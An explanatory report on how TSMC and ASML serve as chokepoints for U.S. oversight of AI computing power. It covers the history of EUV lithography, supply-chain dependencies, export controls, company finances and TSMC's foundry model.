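# TSMC, ASML and U.S. Oversight of AI Computing Power

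## The two companies and the argument for cooperation

The production of advanced computer chips depends heavily on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and the Dutch company ASML. TSMC manufactures most of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on those processors. Neither company is American, but both use American technology, and American firms design most of these chips.

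Researchers and campaigners who want governments to oversee AI often start from TSMC and ASML. They reason that a government able to monitor or limit compute, the processing power behind AI systems, could monitor or limit AI itself. Many also expect the two companies to help the United States do this. Their reason, the cooperation argument, is that both companies depend on the U.S. supply chain and will therefore probably go along with U.S. oversight of compute.

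### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the repetitive arithmetic that AI systems perform. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. Google has its own AI chips, called TPUs. Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factories. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software and send the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms.

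The foundry's factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* describes the cycle that produces each layer. Machines first deposit a film of material on the wafer. Lithography machines then use light to print a circuit pattern on it from a master plate called a photomask. Other machines etch the pattern permanently into the layer and clean away the waste, and the cycle begins again. Each generation of this process is called a node and has a name in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. The number once gave the size of the smallest features on the chip. It no longer measures any one thing, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

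The next step is advanced packaging, which joins processor dies (the individual chips cut from the wafer) and stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single unit, because an AI processor needs its memory very close by. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, has no rival at comparable scale or yield, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron build the packaged chips into servers for data centres, the largest of which hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

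TSMC handles the middle stages of this work, fabrication and packaging, for customers who design chips but have no fabs of their own. Advanced nodes, those of 7 nm and below, brought in 74 percent of its wafer revenue in 2025, according to company reporting cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

ASML sells and services the lithography machines that other companies use to make chips. Its older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Japan's Nikon also sells DUV machines and had about 9 percent of the market for the most advanced type, immersion DUV, according to Lin's figures from around 2021. ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print with light of a much shorter wavelength. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes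 an EUV machine as the size of a bus, weighing 200 tons and costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the machines go to TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

### Why oversight plans start with hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why compute is the part of AI that a government can control. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in one place, and such places are hard to hide. A data centre like the one that trained GPT-4 probably has a power capacity above 100 megawatts, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 of that size existed in 2023.

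Chips are also easy to withhold. Whoever physically holds a chip can disconnect it, and a chip that is busy with one user's work can't do another's. A published algorithm is hard to withhold because anyone can easily copy it. According to the paper, the U.S. government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Inspectors can also count chips and use their published specifications to estimate computing capacity, but they can't measure a research team's talent this way.

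Few plants make AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors would have to monitor fewer than 20 fabs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run. It also notes that China's domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. According to the same paper, selling a chip has a fairly short-lived effect because the chip is useful for AI work for only a few years, whereas a lithography machine keeps producing chips. This is why ASML matters even to people mainly concerned about the chips.

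An overseer can't learn from any of this what the chips are doing once they are installed. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding out would require data centre owners to monitor and report how customers use their computers, which raises privacy problems.

### The premises

The cooperation argument tends to turn up in fragments. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, writes in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, that checking compliance with a limit on AI computing would need only the "involvement and cooperation of a handful of large companies". He names ASML and TSMC among the bottlenecks but offers little on why they would cooperate. The essay on the If Anyone Builds It website observes that the key suppliers are mostly in countries traditionally allied with the United States, and leaves the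 inference to the reader. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI needs chips that pass through ASML's machines and TSMC's fabs.
2. Both companies depend on the United States for inputs and customers, and both are exposed to its law.
3. Defying the U.S. government would cost either company more than complying.
4. So both will probably cooperate with U.S. oversight of compute.

TSMC can buy EUV machines only from ASML, and the designers of AI chips have few alternatives to TSMC. A May 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, on what was holding back the growth of AI computing: "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption" (CNAS 2026). Sastry and colleagues note, however, that some analysts think a manufacturer could make high-end chips without EUV, with a significant loss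 of efficiency.

According to Lin, American suppliers have 96 percent of the market for chip-design software. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, had 91 percent of the market for plasma deposition tools and 84 percent for one of the two main kinds of dry etching tool. A foundry that lost those suppliers would have few places to buy replacements. For ASML, the premise refers instead to the American technology inside its own machines. *Beyond Chips*, a 2026 policy paper from American Action Forum, puts the American share of value added in the wider equipment business at 41 percent in 2024, with Europe and Japan at 24 percent each.

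TSMC's American customers dominate AI computing. American Action Forum attributes 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 to Nvidia, 18 percent to Google and 11 percent to Amazon. ASML's link to American buyers is less direct. Intel is the only American company among its three big EUV customers, but TSMC uses ASML's machines to fill American orders.

The legal tie needs some vocabulary:

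- An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer or destination.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the agency of the U.S. Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.
- The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign companies, organisations and people to whom nobody may send specified goods without a licence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these controls as the hardware-based enforcement method furthest along in practice. They matter to companies outside the United States because, under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for products made in Taiwan or the Netherlands if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment.

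The remaining claim is that companies would lose less by complying than by defying Washington. A company that defies Washington risks losing suppliers and customers, while one that complies gives up some sales and bears whatever burden the oversight brings. Aguirre expects that burden to be light because AI hardware is a relatively small part of the business for most of the companies involved, though not for Nvidia. The comparison also depends on whether the companies believe Washington would carry out its threat. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, a 2026 study of the U.S.-Taiwan chip partnership, holds that the United States could not secure its AI supply chain without Taiwan's cooperation. If American suppliers cut TSMC off, Nvidia would lose its manufacturer.

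### What "cooperation" can mean

The word in the conclusion covers at least four kinds of behaviour, and a company or country may accept one while resisting another.

Obeying binding U.S. rules is the least demanding form of cooperation. If BIS requires a licence and refuses the company's application, the company does not ship the machine. It has cooperated in this sense even if it publicly objects to the rule.

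A home government may also adopt rules that match the American ones. According to Lin, the Netherlands and Japan have both put export controls on EUV and some immersion DUV machines. In that case, the Dutch government is cooperating with Washington, and ASML is obeying Dutch law. Washington cares about matching rules because, as American Action Forum explains, when allied controls are looser, foreign companies can take the business that American suppliers have to refuse. An April 2026 commentary from CNAS calls allied coordination the "real challenge" in extending controls on chipmaking machines.

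A company can do more than the law requires. A foundry might turn away a customer it could legally serve, or report a suspicious order before a rule obliges it to. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2023) thinks that if the U.S. government asked companies that train AI to stop their largest training runs, most would complain but comply, even without a clear means of enforcement. His prediction is about companies that use chips, so it doesn't necessarily apply to those that make chips or chipmaking tools.

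Accepting new oversight aimed at AI itself would be a bigger step. Export controls mostly govern who may receive a chip. The regime in *How to Catch a GPU* would track every new AI chip in scope from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes requiring hardware makers that do business with the U.S. government to build chips that, in large clusters, need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

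An export ban and a worldwide cap on AI computing also have different commercial stakes. While TSMC is short of capacity, it can replace a Chinese customer lost to a ban by selling the same wafers to someone else. A cap might shrink the market for everyone, although Aguirre argues in *Close the Gates* that AI systems under his cap would still need huge amounts of specialised hardware. A company's record of obeying export controls is therefore only indirect evidence of how it would respond to a cap.

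Each of these can be willing or coerced. A company or government cooperates willingly if it would do the same without a threat, because it shares the aim or gains from the arrangement. It is coerced if it cooperates because it fears the penalty. The two can look identical from outside until the threat weakens, and both motives can be present at once. When the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a U.S.-led alliance on the chip supply chain, Tom's Hardware wrote that membership might reduce Dutch exposure to Beijing while inviting more oversight, and possibly coercion, from Washington. The argument for cooperation doesn't depend on goodwill, because a credible threat is enough if the premise about costs holds.

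### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019) offer a theory of threats of this sort in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that economic networks grow lopsided because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, large hubs are cheaper to run, and companies at the centre learn faster than those at the edge. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency or market power, but a state with authority over a hub can then use it to coerce others. This contradicts the older liberal view that global trade spreads power around and makes countries equally vulnerable to one another.

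Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a network hub. It can collect information that passes through the hub (the panopticon effect), or it can cut an opponent off from the hub or penalise its use (the chokepoint effect). Either way, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions capable of giving the orders. When hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

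Their two detailed cases are from finance and the internet. SWIFT, the messaging service that some 11,000 financial institutions use for payment instructions, is based near Brussels, and the United States could turn it into a chokepoint only by working with its allies. American agencies could gather enormous amounts of information from the internet because so much traffic ran through American companies, but the government had no institutions for making those companies shut other countries out. TSMC and ASML look more like SWIFT because they are hubs in friendly countries, which Washington can reach partly through its own law and partly through other governments.

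Edward Fishman writes in *Foreign Affairs* that a hub must have a near monopoly. His examples include the dollar, which figures in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, and Nvidia, which has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips. ASML meets this standard in EUV lithography.

Farrell and Newman also argue that the more a state uses its position, the more reason others have to escape it. They may build substitutes, withdraw from the network or look for hubs of their own to exploit. In 2018 the United States moved to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, and Farrell and Newman think this pushed the Chinese government to seriously rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) applies the same logic to AI hardware. Export controls work for as long as the United States dominates key parts of the chip supply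 chain, but over time foreign buyers may switch to other technologies or rearrange their suppliers to escape U.S. rules.

Farrell and Newman expect rivals to weaken the system slowly. Allies could change it faster because they are more likely to control important hubs or be able to build alternatives. Farrell and Newman write that European governments had tolerated U.S. pressure on their companies because they shared values and interests with the United States and gained more than they lost. These governments would tolerate it only as long as the gains outweighed the losses. In a footnote, Farrell and Newman add that businesses may also try to disentangle themselves from the network once state control harms them more than the network benefits them.

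## ASML and EUV lithography, 1984–2018

ASML became the only maker of EUV machines with a lot of outside help. American laboratories did much of the early research on EUV, Intel paid for a large part of it, and ASML accepted American conditions to share in the results. ASML looks heavily dependent on the United States from this history, but judging by the parts in its machines, it depends at least as much on Germany.

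### Why lithography limits chipmaking

Lithography prints the patterns that a fab's other machines follow when they deposit and etch material. To make smaller transistors, a chipmaker must be able to print finer lines. Factory Settings' *How ASML Got EUV* credits lithography with much of the progress of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip tends to double every two years.

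The physics of light sets how fine the lines can be. The standard formula is:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

"Feature" here means one line in a row of evenly spaced lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer, and a wider cone gives a sharper image. The aperture can't exceed 1 in air, but immersion DUV machines reach 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else that affects the print, such as the mask design, the angle of the light and the quality of the light-sensitive coating (photoresist) that records the pattern. Engineers have spent decades lowering k1, but it can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

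| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | k1 | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | about 40 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.30 | about 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.30 | about 7 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength one-fourteenth as long as DUV light, but EUV machines print lines just over three times finer because their optics focus a much narrower cone of light. High-NA machines, ASML's newest type, partly make up for this with larger mirrors.

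Despite this resolution limit, chipmakers can use immersion DUV machines for modern chips through multiple patterning. They split one dense layer of the circuit between two or more masks and print them in turn. For example, if a machine can print lines 40 nm wide with 40 nm gaps, the lines repeat every 80 nm. The chipmaker thins the lines, shifts a second mask by 40 nm and prints another thin line in every gap. The lines now repeat every 40 nm, and a further round can halve the spacing again.

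Multiple patterning adds time and waste. Every pass needs its own mask, coating, exposure, etch and clean, and each new set of lines has to land within a few nanometres of the right place or the chip may not work. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a history published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites ASML's estimate that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV. In *EUV lithography*, a set of slides from ASML and its light-source maker Cymer, Banine (2013) argued that moving to the 10 nm node with EUV would cut a chip's area by half, while immersion with triple patterning would cut it by only about a quarter.

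That forecast came from a seller, and chipmakers went without EUV for longer than it implied. TSMC brought out its first 7 nm chips in 2018 without EUV. It then used EUV for five or six layers at 7 nm and for 14 at 5 nm, according to EUV Litho, which follows the technology for the industry. DUV is therefore a real but costly substitute for EUV, and Lin notes that the Chinese foundry SMIC is widely reported to have used DUV to reach 7 nm.

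### Inside an EUV machine

No lamp produces useful light at 13.5 nm, so an EUV machine makes its light from plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin across a chamber at 70 metres a second, according to ASML, and VerWey puts the rate at 50,000 droplets a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, about 30 micrometres across, into a disc, which gives the next pulse a broader target. The second pulse is far stronger and turns the disc into plasma at about 500,000 degrees, according to the Japanese research agency NEDO, and the plasma gives off EUV light.

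The pulses come from a carbon dioxide laser that the German company TRUMPF developed with ASML. The laser strengthens a small seed pulse through four amplifiers. According to TRUMPF's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, the two companies steadied the beam with a module that isolates the seed from the amplifiers. They took it from prototype to industrial product in nine months.

Getting the light to the wafer is as hard as making it. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where a DUV machine uses lenses. The mirrors gather the light from the plasma, shape it, direct it onto the mask, which is itself a patterned mirror, and then shrink the reflected pattern onto the wafer. Even a nearly flawless EUV mirror, with its many thin layers, reflects only about 70 percent of the light. About 49 percent is left after two reflections and about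 2 percent (0.7 to the power of 11) after eleven, so a 250-watt source puts only a few watts on the wafer.

A weak light source lengthens exposures, leaving fewer wafers over which to spread the cost of the machine. In the TRUMPF interview, ASML called 125 wafers an hour the "magic number" for cost efficiency. The company took years to reach it. Slides ASML presented in 2018 show a machine processing 140 wafers an hour with a 246-watt source, when customers had 34 EUV systems running. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML's chief financial officer says that by 2025 most of the standard EUV machines the company sold could process 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model.

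### How ASML became the only supplier

The electronics company Philips and the equipment maker ASMI founded ASM Lithography (ASML) in 1984. Its first premises were a leaky shed beside a Philips office in Eindhoven, according to ASML's history. Martin van den Brink, who joined in the 1980s and later led its technology, recalls in MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard* (2024) that the company sold few machines until the 1990s and "almost went bankrupt several times". ASML went public in 1995. In *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a report for the U.S. Congress, Schacht and McLoughlin (1998) reported that Japan's Nikon had 50 percent of the world market for steppers, the lithography machines of the day, while Canon had 29 percent, ASML had 10 percent, and all the American makers together had less than 10 percent.

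EUV began outside ASML. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented early results in 1986 to an audience that, as VerWey recounts, seemed unwilling to believe him. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories took a similar proposal to the U.S. government that year and got an "extremely negative" review, on the grounds that chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micron (100 nm). By 1988, scientists in the laser fusion programme at Lawrence Livermore, a U.S. national laboratory, had picked up Kinoshita's work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding advanced lithography in 1991 and had spent an estimated $1 billion when it stopped in 2005. Researchers called the technique soft X-ray projection lithography until 1993, when they switched to "extreme ultraviolet", partly to avoid association with X-ray lithography, which didn't work.

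The Department of Energy funded a national EUV programme from 1994, then dropped it in budget cuts. Intel stepped in to keep the researchers together. *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile published by the optics society SPIE, describes how Intel's research director proposed a billion-dollar, industry-wide bet on EUV. Andy Grove, who ran Intel, pounded the table in anger, but gave way after Gordon Moore said he saw no alternative.

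In 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD formed a consortium, EUV LLC. It agreed to pay three national laboratories (Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley) $250 million over three years, the full cost of their EUV research. Other American companies could join for at least $5 million, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). In return the members got the rights to the resulting inventions and access to more than 100 laboratory researchers.

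The consortium still needed a company to build the machines, and American policy on that choice shaped the market. EUV LLC was negotiating with Nikon, the largest supplier. Critics objected that a Japanese competitor might use taxpayer-funded technology to put American toolmakers out of business. Supporters replied that the consortium was paying for the research and had a right to choose the best manufacturer, and that existing export controls and a requirement to manufacture in the United States provided enough protection. The Commerce Department held a forum on a possible all-American consortium, which it hoped would help the country "regain leadership" in lithography.

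The government ultimately kept the technology from Japanese toolmakers. VerWey quotes the consortium's former head, who wrote that its early failure to foresee this had prevented "a robust competitive environment" in EUV.

ASML benefited. Intel wanted it in to speed up the work, and Dutch ownership was politically easier than Japanese. Some officials still worried about handing publicly funded inventions to a foreign company, so VerWey reports that ASML made three promises when it joined in 1999:

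- It would build a factory in the United States comparable in scale to its Dutch one.
- It would buy 55 percent of the components of its future commercial EUV systems from American suppliers.
- It would share the technology from EUCLIDES, the smaller European EUV programme that it led.

ASML cooperated willingly. It gave Washington commitments on jobs and purchasing in return for laboratory research it could hardly have funded alone. This exchange is weak evidence of how ASML would respond to a demand that would lose it customers.

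EUV's success was still uncertain. In 1997 a task force at SEMATECH, the American chip industry's research consortium, had ranked it fourth among the possible successors to DUV. ASML kept a joint venture with Applied Materials on a rival electron-beam method until early 2001. Nikon backed another electron-beam design alongside EUV, and Canon spent heavily on X-ray lithography.

In 2000, ASML offered to buy Silicon Valley Group, an American toolmaker and the fourth-largest lithography company. The United States approved the purchase in 2001 after a long national security review, on condition that ASML sell Tinsley, an optics business that had worked on the Hubble Space Telescope. The purchase made ASML the world's largest lithography company and brought it closer to Intel, which had traditionally bought its machines from Silicon Valley Group. It also left the United States without a lithography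 toolmaker of its own.

EUV LLC closed in 2004, having built a working prototype but no machine that a fab could buy. Meanwhile, engineers kept improving DUV, which made EUV less urgent. In 2005 a keynote speaker at an industry event predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." ASML shipped prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009. ASML delivered its first pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 for $120 million, compared with the $15 million to $20 million toolmakers had been quoting in 2001. Nikon, facing the same costs, dropped out in 2011.

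By 2012 ASML was short of cash, so it asked its biggest customers to pay for further development in exchange for shares. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. In 2013 ASML completed its $2.5 billion purchase of Cymer, a San Diego company that made light sources. Intel had put $20 million into Cymer a decade earlier to keep it going.

ASML shipped the first production EUV machine in 2013, and Samsung and TSMC sold the first products made with the technology in 2019. Developing EUV took more than 30 years, and the companies that needed the machines paid for much of the work before they knew whether it would succeed.

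### American parts and German parts

An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from some 5,000 suppliers, and ASML reportedly makes only 15 percent of it in-house. The company doesn't publish a full breakdown by country. VerWey pieced together a list of known suppliers, and these are the ones for the machine itself:

| Part | Known suppliers |
|---|---|
| Laser and light source | Cymer (U.S., owned by ASML), TRUMPF (Germany) |
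| Source vessel | VDL (Netherlands) |
| Mirrors | Zeiss (Germany), Berliner Glas (Germany, owned by ASML) |
| Wafer handling | VDL (Netherlands), Berliner Glas (Germany, owned by ASML) |
| Measurement | HENSOLDT (Germany), ASML (Netherlands) |

Only one American company is on the list of known suppliers, and ASML owns it. The list doesn't show the value of each supplier's parts, and it leaves out most of the 5,000 suppliers. Still, the machine doesn't appear to have 55 percent American components, and the 1999 promise may not describe what ASML ships now.

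Cymer's light source is the most important American input to ASML's EUV machines. The machines cannot work without it, and Cymer's engineers in San Diego would be very hard to replace. TSMC relies on separate American companies, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, that could stop selling to it if Washington ordered them to. ASML, by contrast, owns Cymer, but the subsidiary's factory, engineers and much of its know-how are in California, within reach of American law. How far American content lets Washington control machines shipped from the Netherlands became a serious legal question only with the export disputes from 2018.

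ASML's other large American operation is in Wilton, Connecticut, where it builds modules for lithography machines at a site it acquired with Silicon Valley Group. Wilton was ASML's largest American research and manufacturing site in 2022, with about 2,000 employees, according to ExecutiveGov (2022). The Commerce Department expected an expansion there to add 1,000 jobs within two years. The same year, California approved terms for a $14 million grant to ASML in exchange for at least 500 new full-time jobs, according to the *ASML US LP CCGP Agreement* (2022) from GO-Biz, the state's business development office.

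Research ties also continued after EUV LLC ended. ASML has worked with Livermore to model tin plasma, using the laboratory's supercomputers and laser fusion experience, according to the trade site I-Connect007. NEDO describes a later Livermore project on a new kind of laser for lithography, in which ASML's San Diego staff and a Dutch research centre took part.

EUV machines need constant servicing by specialists, whom ASML trains near its customers. It opened a training centre in Phoenix, Arizona, in November 2025, one of nine worldwide. Similar sites had already opened in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands (Arizona Commerce Authority, 2025). The Phoenix centre supports American fabs, and ASML could probably train engineers for other countries without it.

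The German company Zeiss supplies all the optics for ASML's EUV machines. The two companies have worked on EUV together since the 1990s, and in 2016 ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9 percent of Zeiss's chip-optics business. ASML has no second source for these mirrors. If the German government blocked deliveries of Zeiss's mirrors or TRUMPF's lasers, production would halt, just as it would if the United States cut off the light sources.

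A customer also needs Japanese materials and equipment to use the machine. Japanese companies make the mask blanks and much of the photoresist. According to Lin, the Japanese companies Screen and Tokyo Electron together hold 96 percent of the market for the tools that coat wafers with photoresist.

This weakens one inference in the cooperation argument. ASML would suffer badly if it lost access to the United States, as the second premise states. But Germany could do comparable damage, so the United States isn't the only country with leverage over ASML. In a serious conflict between Washington and European governments, ASML would have irreplaceable suppliers on both sides.

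### Sales, prices and customers

ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 and spent €4.7 billion on research and development, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It sold 300 new and 27 refurbished lithography machines that year, 91 fewer than in 2024, according to *Lithography systems* by the German technology site heise. Revenue still rose because more of the machines were EUV machines.

EUV systems brought in €11.6 billion, up 39 percent from a year earlier, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. That was more than a third of all sales, from a small share of the machines sold. Published prices run from about $150 million for earlier production models to $400 million for the newest, so the total implies that ASML sold a few dozen EUV machines that year. Service and upgrades for machines already in use earned another €8.2 billion. This work gives ASML a continuing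 stake in its customers' fabs, and governments can restrict it after a machine has left the factory.

Growth sped up in 2026. In January, ASML expected 2026 sales of €34 billion to €39 billion. By July, after selling 153 new lithography machines in the first half, it was forecasting €43 billion to €45 billion (ASML, 2026). Third-quarter sales were a record €11.7 billion, and net income was €4.96 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). It now says the planned capacity won't meet demand in either year.

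Besides TSMC, Samsung and Intel, ASML's main customers are the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron. By number of machines, China took 33 percent in 2025, South Korea 25 percent, Taiwan 22 percent and the United States 12 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. China's share was 41 percent in 2024. China buys DUV and other less advanced equipment, so its share of revenue is smaller than its share of machines. ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of revenue in 2026.

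A fifth of sales is still a lot to give up. The long queue for EUV machines offsets only part of the loss, because a customer waiting for an EUV machine won't buy the DUV machine that a Chinese fab can no longer have. If ASML had to choose between the two markets on direct sales alone, it would not clearly choose the American one, but the American orders that TSMC fills make that market more important to ASML.

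### Possible rivals

Nikon, ASML's small competitor in immersion DUV, is stronger in older machines. By Lin's figures, it has 43 percent of the market for dry 193 nm DUV scanners, which work without the film of water. Nikon left EUV development in 2011, and to return it would have to rebuild its programme from the point where the costs became unbearable. It would also need mirrors, and ASML partly owns the company with the most experience in making them.

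Chipmakers are planning as though no rival to ASML will appear soon. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that Samsung and TSMC announced in September 2026 that they would adopt High-NA machines, which cost up to $400 million each. Samsung plans to use them in manufacturing by 2028 and TSMC by 2030, according to The Daily Upside's *ASML inks advanced EUV lithography deals with chip titans TSMC, Samsung*. Intel already uses High-NA machines in volume production.

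The new machines expose only half the area of a standard EUV exposure at a time, which is a drawback for chips with large dies. AI processors have some of the largest. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, an industry newsletter, expects this to slow adoption, but considers geopolitics a bigger obstacle to ASML's growth than technology or demand.

The best-known American challenger is xLight, a start-up backed by Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive. In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a non-binding letter of intent to provide up to $150 million in return for shares. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that America had "ceded the frontier of advanced lithography to others", according to insideHPC's *Taking on ASML* (2025).

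xLight wants to replace the tin droplets with a free-electron laser, which accelerates electrons to nearly the speed of light and sends them through magnets that make them emit EUV light. van Gerven (2025), in *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*, calls this a fundamentally different approach from ASML's. The equipment would be far too big to fit inside a lithography machine. Kelez, in *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, a set of xLight's own slides, shows a central utility building that pipes light to two neighbouring fabs, an arrangement the company calls "light as a service". The slides plan for sources of up to 3,000 watts. More power would shorten exposures, for the reason the mirror arithmetic gives.

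The money was for a prototype, which is far from a source that runs day and night in a fab. EUV LLC had a prototype in its last years, and the industry then needed about 15 more years to bring a product to market. A single failure in a shared source could also stop every machine connected to it.

Even if its technology works, xLight would be a supplier to ASML, not the competitor that Lutnick's remark suggests. It makes light sources but has no scanner. Its slides name ASML as the partner, and insideHPC reports that it hopes to integrate its light sources into ASML's machines. If xLight succeeds, ASML would keep its monopoly on scanners and gain another critical American supplier, this time one it doesn't own and in which the U.S. government might hold shares.

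## TSMC and the manufacture of AI chips, 1987–2026

TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). Samsung and Intel also buy EUV machines from ASML, so access to the machines can't fully explain TSMC's lead. TSMC also has a business model that attracted most of the large chip designers, and its engineers have learned a great deal from making so many different chips.

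### The foundry model

Morris Chang, an engineer who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, moved to Taiwan in 1985 to run the government's industrial research institute. He founded TSMC in 1987. The government put up about 48 percent of the starting capital. Philips, which had helped found ASML three years earlier, took 27.5 percent and licensed its manufacturing technology to TSMC. Private Taiwanese investors supplied the rest, some of them under government pressure.

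Chang planned to manufacture other companies' designs and sell no chips of his own. Until then, a designer without a fab had to rent spare capacity from a company that also sold chips. That company could study the design, or drop the customer when its own products were selling well. A foundry that sold no chips removed these risks and spared new chip companies the huge expense of a factory. American engineers started many "fabless" companies on this basis, including Nvidia in 1993. AMD, which had always made its own processors, spun off its fabs in 2009 and later moved its main products to TSMC.

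Apple is an example of why neutrality mattered. Samsung made the processors for the early iPhones while selling competing phones, and in 2014 Apple began moving the work to TSMC. By 2025, TSMC was making 12,682 different products for 534 customers, according to its annual report. With so many customers, it can keep its fabs busy when one market weakens.

Neutrality could also make TSMC wary of some kinds of oversight. The company holds its customers' designs, knows how many wafers each customer orders, and lets only authorised staff see a customer's production data. If a government asked for this information, TSMC would have to consider sharing what its customers trust it to keep private.

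### Yield

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Dust, impurities and small alignment errors ruin some dies on every wafer. Engineers raise the yield by measuring production wafers, tracing each kind of defect to its cause and fixing it. A foundry with more orders has more wafers to learn from, so its yield tends to improve faster. Higher yield lowers the cost of each working chip, which brings in more orders.

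A simple model of yield assumes that defects fall at random and that a single one ruins a die:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

| Defects per cm² | 100 mm² phone chip | 814 mm² AI die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

Halving the defects gives the phone company about 5 percent more working chips and the AI company 50 percent more. AI chip designers therefore have an unusually strong reason to choose the foundry with the fewest defects.

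The model is rough, and foundries keep their yields secret. Designers also make many flawed dies usable by switching off the faulty sections. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 processing blocks, but the company sells it with at most 132 enabled.

Small chips suit a new process while its defect rate is still high, and Apple's phone processors have often been the first chips made on one. TSMC began volume production at 3 nm in 2022. In 2026 it was using that process for the most advanced AI chips, Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's seventh-generation TPU, although it had already started making 2 nm chips. New processes are less profitable at first. TSMC earned a record profit in the third quarter of 2026, but its gross margin fell from the previous quarter because it was shipping more 2 nm chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

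High volume also helps pay for research and new fabs. TSMC spent NT$246 billion (about $8 billion) on research and development in 2025 and $40.9 billion on buildings and equipment, according to TSMC's quarterly management report.

### How Intel fell behind

Intel kept to the older model of designing and making its own processors, and for decades it had the world's most advanced fabs. It lost the lead in the late 2010s. Its 10 nm process, which packed transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7 nm, was due around 2016 but didn't reach high volume until 2019. Intel had tried to shrink the circuits aggressively using DUV and multiple patterning, and too few of the chips worked. In July 2020, it announced that yields on its next process were about a year behind target.

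TSMC took smaller steps, adding EUV to only a few layers at 7 nm before relying on it more at 5 nm. Its engineers therefore learned the new machines on part of a process that already worked. Despite investing heavily in EUV, Intel didn't sell its first EUV-made processors until late 2023.

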